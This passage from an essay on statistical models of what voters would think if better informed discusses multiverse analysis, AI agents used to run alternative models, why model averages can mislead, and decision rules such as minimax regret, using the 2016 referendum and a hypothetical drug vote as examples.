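Both sides also assume that people who are already informed show what less informed people would think if they learned more. Bartels states this assumption as a condition of his conclusion. Lupia and colleagues let information affect different groups differently, but they still use the best-informed Republicans as a guide to what other Republicans would think. They also hold party fixed by analyzing each party separately, so they would miss any effect that learning has by changing people's party.

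Manski calls contradictory predictions from different assumptions "dueling certitudes". Someone who read only one of the two papers would get a confident answer about what informed Americans would have thought. It would have been more useful to publish both estimates together and say that the difference depends on whether one assumes that information affects everyone alike.

The referendum model has the same weakness. As Ahlstrom-Vij describes it, each of his three versions has one coefficient for knowledge, so in the model learning more moves every voter toward Remain, whatever their party. His check on the controls couldn't show whether informed Conservatives would have moved the other way.

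### Running every defensible model

A modeler could try to settle such disputes by running every defensible model, which researchers call a *multiverse analysis*. Suppose the modeler has to decide whether to control for party, whether to control for authoritarian attitudes, whether to let information affect groups differently, which of two knowledge tests to use, and whether to count "don't know" as a wrong answer. Five choices with two options each give 32 models. Running all 32 is better than changing one choice at a time, because controlling for party may change the result a little in one model and a lot in another.

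Political scientists have found that such choices can matter a great deal. *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science* (2025) varies several of them together, including the control variables and the sample. The Social Policy Association's *Taking stock of welfare state determinants* describes using this approach to explain public social spending, and notes that the differing results all came from reasonable, widely used modeling decisions. So a modeler can't always blame an inconvenient result on a bad model.

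A list of choices can also leave out the ones that matter. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau et al., 2022), 73 research teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. Their results ranged from large negative to large positive effects, and the teams' choices in designing their tests explained very little of the variation.

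AI agents have made this kind of analysis much easier. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used them to test alternative models for 324 papers. One agent fixed the list of models before any agent estimated an alternative, so no agent could choose models based on the results they gave. A public body that used predicted verdicts could adopt the same rule.

But agents also have their own tendencies. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses on the same financial data, and much of the variation came from differences between the AI models that ran them, each of which tended to use particular measures. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment in which the choice of AI model and its assigned persona could steer the results, even among analyses that passed a check for sound methods. About a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered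 from the agents' analyses didn't fit a standard list, and at least one of those decisions changed a conclusion. Someone who wanted a particular range of results could therefore get it partly by choosing the agents, much as Cummins could make simulated survey respondents look accurate or inaccurate by changing the configuration.

### What an average hides

Averaging the reasonable models, as Ahlstrom-Vij proposes, puts informed support for Remain in the referendum survey at about 54%. An average is useful because it gives one answer and depends less on any single modeler's preferences.

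The verdict also depends on which models someone includes. Suppose three models of opinion on the cancer drug predict informed support of 60%, 58% and 46%. The average is 54.7%. If someone adds four slightly different versions of the third model, each also predicting 46%, the average falls to 49.7% and the majority disappears, although nobody has learned anything new about the drug or the public. People who see only the average can't tell that this happened.

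Giving more weight to models that fit the data better doesn't solve the problem. In the referendum example, the model that included authoritarian attitudes fit best and had the smallest information effect. Its better fit to how people voted doesn't show that Ahlstrom-Vij was wrong to leave those attitudes out of his main model, because the dispute is about what would change if people learned more.

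An average can also mix answers to different questions. One model might predict what Ruth would think if she learned more but kept her party, and another what she would think if she learned more and could change her party. If the first gives her a 40% chance of supporting the drug and the second gives her 70%, the average of 55% doesn't describe her under either assumption. It would be better to report both figures and say which question each one answers.

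Agreement between models can be misleading too. Suppose each model's estimate is

$$\text{estimate}_j=\text{true value}+b+e_j$$

where $b$ is an error that all the models share and $e_j$ is an error particular to model $j$. Averaging many models can make the $e_j$ cancel out, but it leaves $b$ untouched. The models will also agree with each other just as closely whether $b$ is zero or very large.

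All three referendum models assume that uninformed people, once informed, would think like informed people with the same measured traits. Suppose informed people also tend to have some unmeasured trait, such as friends abroad, that adds 4 points to each estimate of the informed Remain vote. The correct figures would then run from 47.9% to 51.7%, but the models would still produce the same estimates. The agreement among those estimates is evidence that the choice among these controls doesn't decide the direction, but not that the shared assumption is true. To test that assumption, a modeler needs a method that doesn't rely on it, such as informing a random sample of people and asking them again.

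### Deciding with a range

Publishing the range avoids some of these problems, especially if the modeler lists the assumption behind each figure, as Goldin and Reck do. Readers can then ignore figures based on assumptions they don't believe. But trying more models can widen the range and never narrow it, so careful modelers may seem less certain than careless ones. The extremes may also come from a few odd combinations, as with the half-million sets of statements for the Belgian voting advice site. Showing how many models give each result helps, though nearly identical models can distort that count as well.

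One cautious rule for a government that still has to act is to follow a predicted verdict only when the whole range is on one side of 50%. If people who know nothing about the drug would differ from informed people by at most 15 points, support lies between 49.5% and 70.5%, so the prediction would not be enough for the government to start paying for the drug. This rule protects people from a model that is slightly wrong, but it favors whatever default applies when the range is inconclusive, and someone has to choose that default.

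Dominitz and Manski describe another rule, *minimax regret*. The *regret* of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best available action would have, and the rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the harm from a wrong decision is proportional to how far informed support is from 50%. If the government pays for the drug, its regret is at most 0.5, because support can't be below 49.5%. If it refuses, its regret could be as high as 20.5. The government would therefore pay under minimax regret, but not under the cautious rule.

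Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory doesn't show which reasonable rule is best. The choice depends partly on how bad it is to override people's actual votes by mistake, compared with letting an uninformed majority decide. A country could settle both this and the idealization before anyone runs the model.

Even then, the rule only works if the range includes the assumptions that people dispute. Suppose Britain had agreed in advance to let the 2016 result stand unless every reasonable model gave Remain a majority. Adding any of the three original effects to the actual vote gives Remain a majority, so the prediction would have overturned the referendum. If the list had also included versions with half the information effect, one of them would have given Remain 49.4%, and the Leave result would have stood.
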